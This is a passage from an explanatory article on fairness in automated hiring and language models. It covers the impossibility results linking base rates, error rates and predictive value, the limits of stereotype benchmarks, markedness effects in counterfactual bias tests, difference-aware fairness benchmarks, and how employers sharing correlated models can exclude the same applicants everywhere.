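If 70% of selections are right, the 350 correct selections in group A come with 150 wrong ones, and the 140 in group B come with 60. Group A has 500 unqualified applicants and group B has 800, so an unqualified applicant is four times as likely to get the job in group A (30%) as in group B (7.5%). Selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

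Adjusting the model only replaces one disparity between the groups with another. If 70% of its selections in group B still had to be right, the false positive rate there would rise only to 10.7%, even if the model selected every qualified member. If the company instead set both error rates at 30% in both groups, the model would select 140 qualified and 240 unqualified members of group B. A "yes" would then be right 70% of the time for group A and 37% of the time for group B, and managers might reasonably start to trust it less for group B.

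In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova also calculated how such gaps affect prison time under a simple sentencing policy. Suppose a high-risk rating means three years in prison instead of one, and the false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%, as in the table. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in the group with the 30% rate then serve an average of 0.45 years longer than those in the other group.

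*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. If scores mean the same thing in both groups, a group's average score must equal its base rate. Suppose unqualified people also average x in both groups and qualified people average y. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too. The base rates must therefore be equal, unless the model is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1.

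Requiring equal selection rates doesn't avoid the conflict between fairness measures. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), equal selection rates are compatible with scores that mean the same thing for each group only if the groups' base rates match, and with equal error rates only if the base rates match or the scores are useless for prediction.

The equation uses only counts of people, so it holds for any way of making the decisions, including a panel of managers, a weighted sum of grades, or a language model that reads the whole résumé and explains its reasoning. Better reasoning can reduce the number of errors, but it can't make all three measures equal across groups while the base rates differ and some errors remain.

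However, the base rates come from records, which may be wrong. If prejudiced managers gave the squares in the earlier hiring example lower ratings, the groups could differ in the records even if their work was equally good. Better labels would then remove part of the conflict.

The conflict can also be small in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that many models satisfy equal error rates and equal PPV together to within a small margin, even when base rates differ moderately. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. A model with both error rates at 10% has a PPV of 90% in one group and 86% in the other, which many employers would accept. With error rates of 30%, the PPVs are 70% and 61%, so the conflict is smaller for more accurate models.

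### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model can't satisfy even one serious measure of fairness across all its uses, and that better data or testing methods would not change this.

Anthis and colleagues begin with fairness through unawareness, which would mean hiding sensitive attributes from the model. In their example sentence, Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", the reader can no longer tell that Alice probably went to Brazil or why the trip was easy. Doing this throughout the training text would remove much of what the model needs to learn.

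Fairness measures such as equal error rates depend on both the model and the people it makes decisions about. Suppose a model has error rates of 30% for both groups at a company where half of each group is qualified. It then satisfies all three kinds of equality. If another company uses the same model with the same error rates, but only 20% of one group's applicants are qualified, a "yes" for that group is right 37% of the time instead of 70%. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on. A court can at least test a risk tool on local defendants, but there is no obvious local population to test a chatbot on.

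Different uses also need different information. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing every attribute that might be sensitive in some use would leave the model with too little information to be useful, and Anthis and colleagues don't think current methods can remove an association for one task while keeping it for others.

Many AI products chain models together, and the whole system can be unfair even if each model is fair. Suppose a résumé screener and an interview scorer each pass half of group A and half of group B, and applicants need to pass both. If the two tools pass the same people in group A but make unrelated choices in group B, the company hires 50% of group A and only 25% of group B.

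The argument also covers fairness to the people who produce information. A search engine can treat cafés fairly by showing each one to a reasonable number of users. But a chatbot explaining how to roast coffee beans may use text from several websites without sending any of them a visitor, so there is no exposure to share fairly.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't given a formal proof or quantified how far a model could partly satisfy these measures. They also say that the older measures conflict in real settings "even to an approximation", a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bell's results.

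The best reply to Anthis and colleagues is that nobody has to assess every use at once. A company that uses a language model to fill one kind of job has a known set of applicants, a cutoff and, eventually, some performance records, so it can calculate selection rates and error rates just as it would for a classifier. Anthis and colleagues recommend this sort of testing. Their argument is strongest against a developer who wants to certify a model as fair before knowing who will use it and for what.

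That is still a lot of work, because people use the same model for a huge number of purposes. Anthis and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help with the testing, but warn that such a system could reinforce its own blind spots.

### Do stereotype tests predict unequal decisions?

Testing each use separately would matter less if one simple test of a model's stereotypes could predict its decisions in all of them. Researchers have studied this since before chatbots, and have mostly found that such tests don't reliably predict a model's decisions.

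In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They measured bias in the embeddings with WEAT, a popular test that checks, for example, whether words for men are closer to words for careers than words for women are. They then compared the WEAT scores with the bias of systems that use the embeddings, such as those that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech. Systems with worse WEAT scores were more biased only in very restricted settings. Often there was no relationship, or the systems with worse scores were less biased.

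Part of the problem was that the two tests could be measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both tests. The correlation became moderate to high on the pronoun task but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 could produce a noticeable gender gap on the pronoun task.

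The problem persists in later language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that one test's strong correlation with bias in use disappeared when the test used a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) examined CrowS-Pairs, the benchmark on which stereotypes appeared early in pretraining. It found that CrowS-Pairs scores were less closely related to bias in classifying occupations than some other measures. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's score on such tests can change while its behaviour in use stays the same.

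In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether short bias tests predict bias in more ordinary uses. They gave seven instruction-tuned models three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs, such as whether "he" or "she" is more likely to follow the name of an occupation. They then had the models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do these jobs, descriptions of typical users for product designers, and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the writing tasks.

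Results from the three writing tasks also barely agreed with one another, so replacing the short tests with one realistic test wouldn't be enough. The study included only seven models, which is few for estimating a correlation, and covered only gender and occupations, but its result is consistent with the older ones.

### Average scores and actual selections

Comparing the average scores a model gives to different groups is closer to a real decision than a stereotype test is, but it can still miss unequal results. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten language models score résumés for four jobs, then simulated an employer choosing the highest-scoring candidates. The gap in average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection rates.

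For example, suppose four men score 10, 10, 10 and 2, and four women all score 8. The one low score pulls the men's average down to 8, so the average gap is zero. But an employer who repeatedly compares a random man with a random woman and picks the higher scorer will choose the man 75% of the time. The models' résumé scores were similarly lopsided, with a few extreme values. Their scores for student essays were more balanced, and there the average gap predicted selection much better, with a correlation of 0.89.

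Cyberey and colleagues recommend a measure called the rank-biserial correlation, which considers every possible pairing of candidates from two groups:

share of pairs the first group wins − share it loses

In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the résumés, the measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap in selection rates. That is not very surprising, since counting who wins each pairing is close to simulating the selection. Measuring rankings therefore makes sense when the decision depends on them. But the company needs scores for applicants like its own, so this measure isn't the easy general test that stereotype benchmarks were supposed to be.

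### Why "White president" is an unusual phrase

Many bias tests change only the group a sentence mentions and count any change in the model's answer as bias. But swapping one word can also change how natural the sentence sounds, which could itself affect the answer.

American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is white, because they treat white as the default. Linguists call this markedness. "Black president" is a fairly common phrase, while "White president" is unusual and may suggest that the text is about race. A test that compares the two phrases changes both the president's race and the kind of text the model seems to be given.

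Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, think this explains a strange result. They fine-tuned ten language models to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then tested them on sentences that named one of six racial groups. In one test set, most models misclassified sentences about white people as negative significantly more often than the average for all six groups. Another set had neutral job descriptions, such as what a cartoonist does, with a race added before the job title. All ten models were less likely than average to misclassify these as positive when the added word was "White". Prompting models without fine-tuning them gave similar results.

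Kohankhaki and colleagues don't believe these results show that the models were prejudiced against white people, and they found similar oddities for default groups in gender and sexuality. But markedness is still a hypothesis. The models also often treated sentences about African Americans more negatively, which markedness doesn't explain, because writers do mention when someone is Black. A direct test would require training a model on text that mentions everyone's race equally often, which would be very expensive.

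An easier check is to also score the sentence without mentioning race. If "a CEO" and "a Black CEO" get similar scores but "a White CEO" gets a lower one, the unusual wording is a likely cause. Tests that signal race through names, as most of the hiring studies did, avoid this problem because résumés normally include names. But names can also suggest class or age, so a difference in scores may not be due to race alone.

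### When different treatment is correct

Tests that swap groups also assume that the right answer never depends on the group. That assumption is sensible for most hiring decisions, but not for every question people ask a chatbot. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that says it applies to both treats the two groups the same, but its answer is wrong. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in 2024 when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

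Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them rewarded treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise when groups differ. The right answer is a group for half of the questions and treating the groups the same for the other half.

Some questions are about facts or law, such as which item a clothing shop with a no-headwear rule could stop a job applicant from wearing, a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop could refuse the cap, but American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. Other questions depend on values, such as which person should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

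The benchmark has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions about real differences on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness falls when the model also sees differences where there are none:

contextual awareness = right groups picked / (right groups picked + groups picked when the answer was "the same")

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions about real differences between groups, and wrongly picks a group on 300 of 1,000 questions where it should have treated the groups the same. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 300), or about 0.67. Random guessing gives one-third on both measures.

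Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but not at difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to differentiate between groups where they shouldn't.

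Critics can reasonably object to some of the benchmark's answers. In one set of questions, extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups count as correct, which many people dispute, and much of the benchmark reflects American law and customs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the parts that match their own values instead of averaging the scores. The factual questions are harder to dismiss, and they are enough to show that treating groups identically can be inaccurate.

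Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think many models can recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter to a question before answering it. Across four sets of value-based questions, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

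This suggests that the ability was often there already. But a model can score higher on difference awareness alone by seeing more differences, so a company should check contextual awareness before using the method. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.1, both recent models, a pair of worked examples from the same question set was also very effective. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's first decision, its final answer didn't always improve and sometimes got worse.

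### The same people rejected everywhere

Each employer in a city could select from two groups at equal rates, and so pass a fairness audit, while one group fared much worse in the job market as a whole. Suppose 20 employers each interview 25% of group A and 25% of group B. In group A, they all choose the same people, so 75% of the group never gets an interview. In group B, their choices are independent, so the share with no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

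Human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one manager dislikes can try elsewhere. Trying elsewhere becomes much harder if many employers use the same model. Using different models helps less than we might expect, because language models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers may therefore make more similar mistakes as they move to better models.

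Kim and colleagues had 20 models score real résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even with 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

Employers' use of the same model also has some benefits for applicants. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person, and each applicant could accept only one job. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when decisions were random, but only about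 twice as likely when every employer used the same model. But employers were worse at hiring the best candidates when they all used one model than when they used the latest models from different companies.

*Monocultural Biases* compares demographic groups, which neither simulation did. It uses ten open models that chose between pairs of made-up candidates in 76 occupations, and counts a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would choose them less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with base models and 17.3% with post-trained ones.

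Most of the increase came from post-trained models agreeing more about qualifications, which is largely what employers want from them. But exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, and age made the biggest difference. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, so an older applicant rejected by one model would have had a harder time finding another that accepted them.

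The profiles were short and artificial, and real employers also use interviews and their own judgment, so these percentages don't measure how many people AI is shutting out of work. They do show why an employer can't detect the problem alone. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on how the decisions of different companies overlap. *Monocultural Biases* recommends that regulators run standardised audits across companies. A regulator could send the same test applications to many employers' systems, count the candidates every system rejects, and record which groups they belong to.
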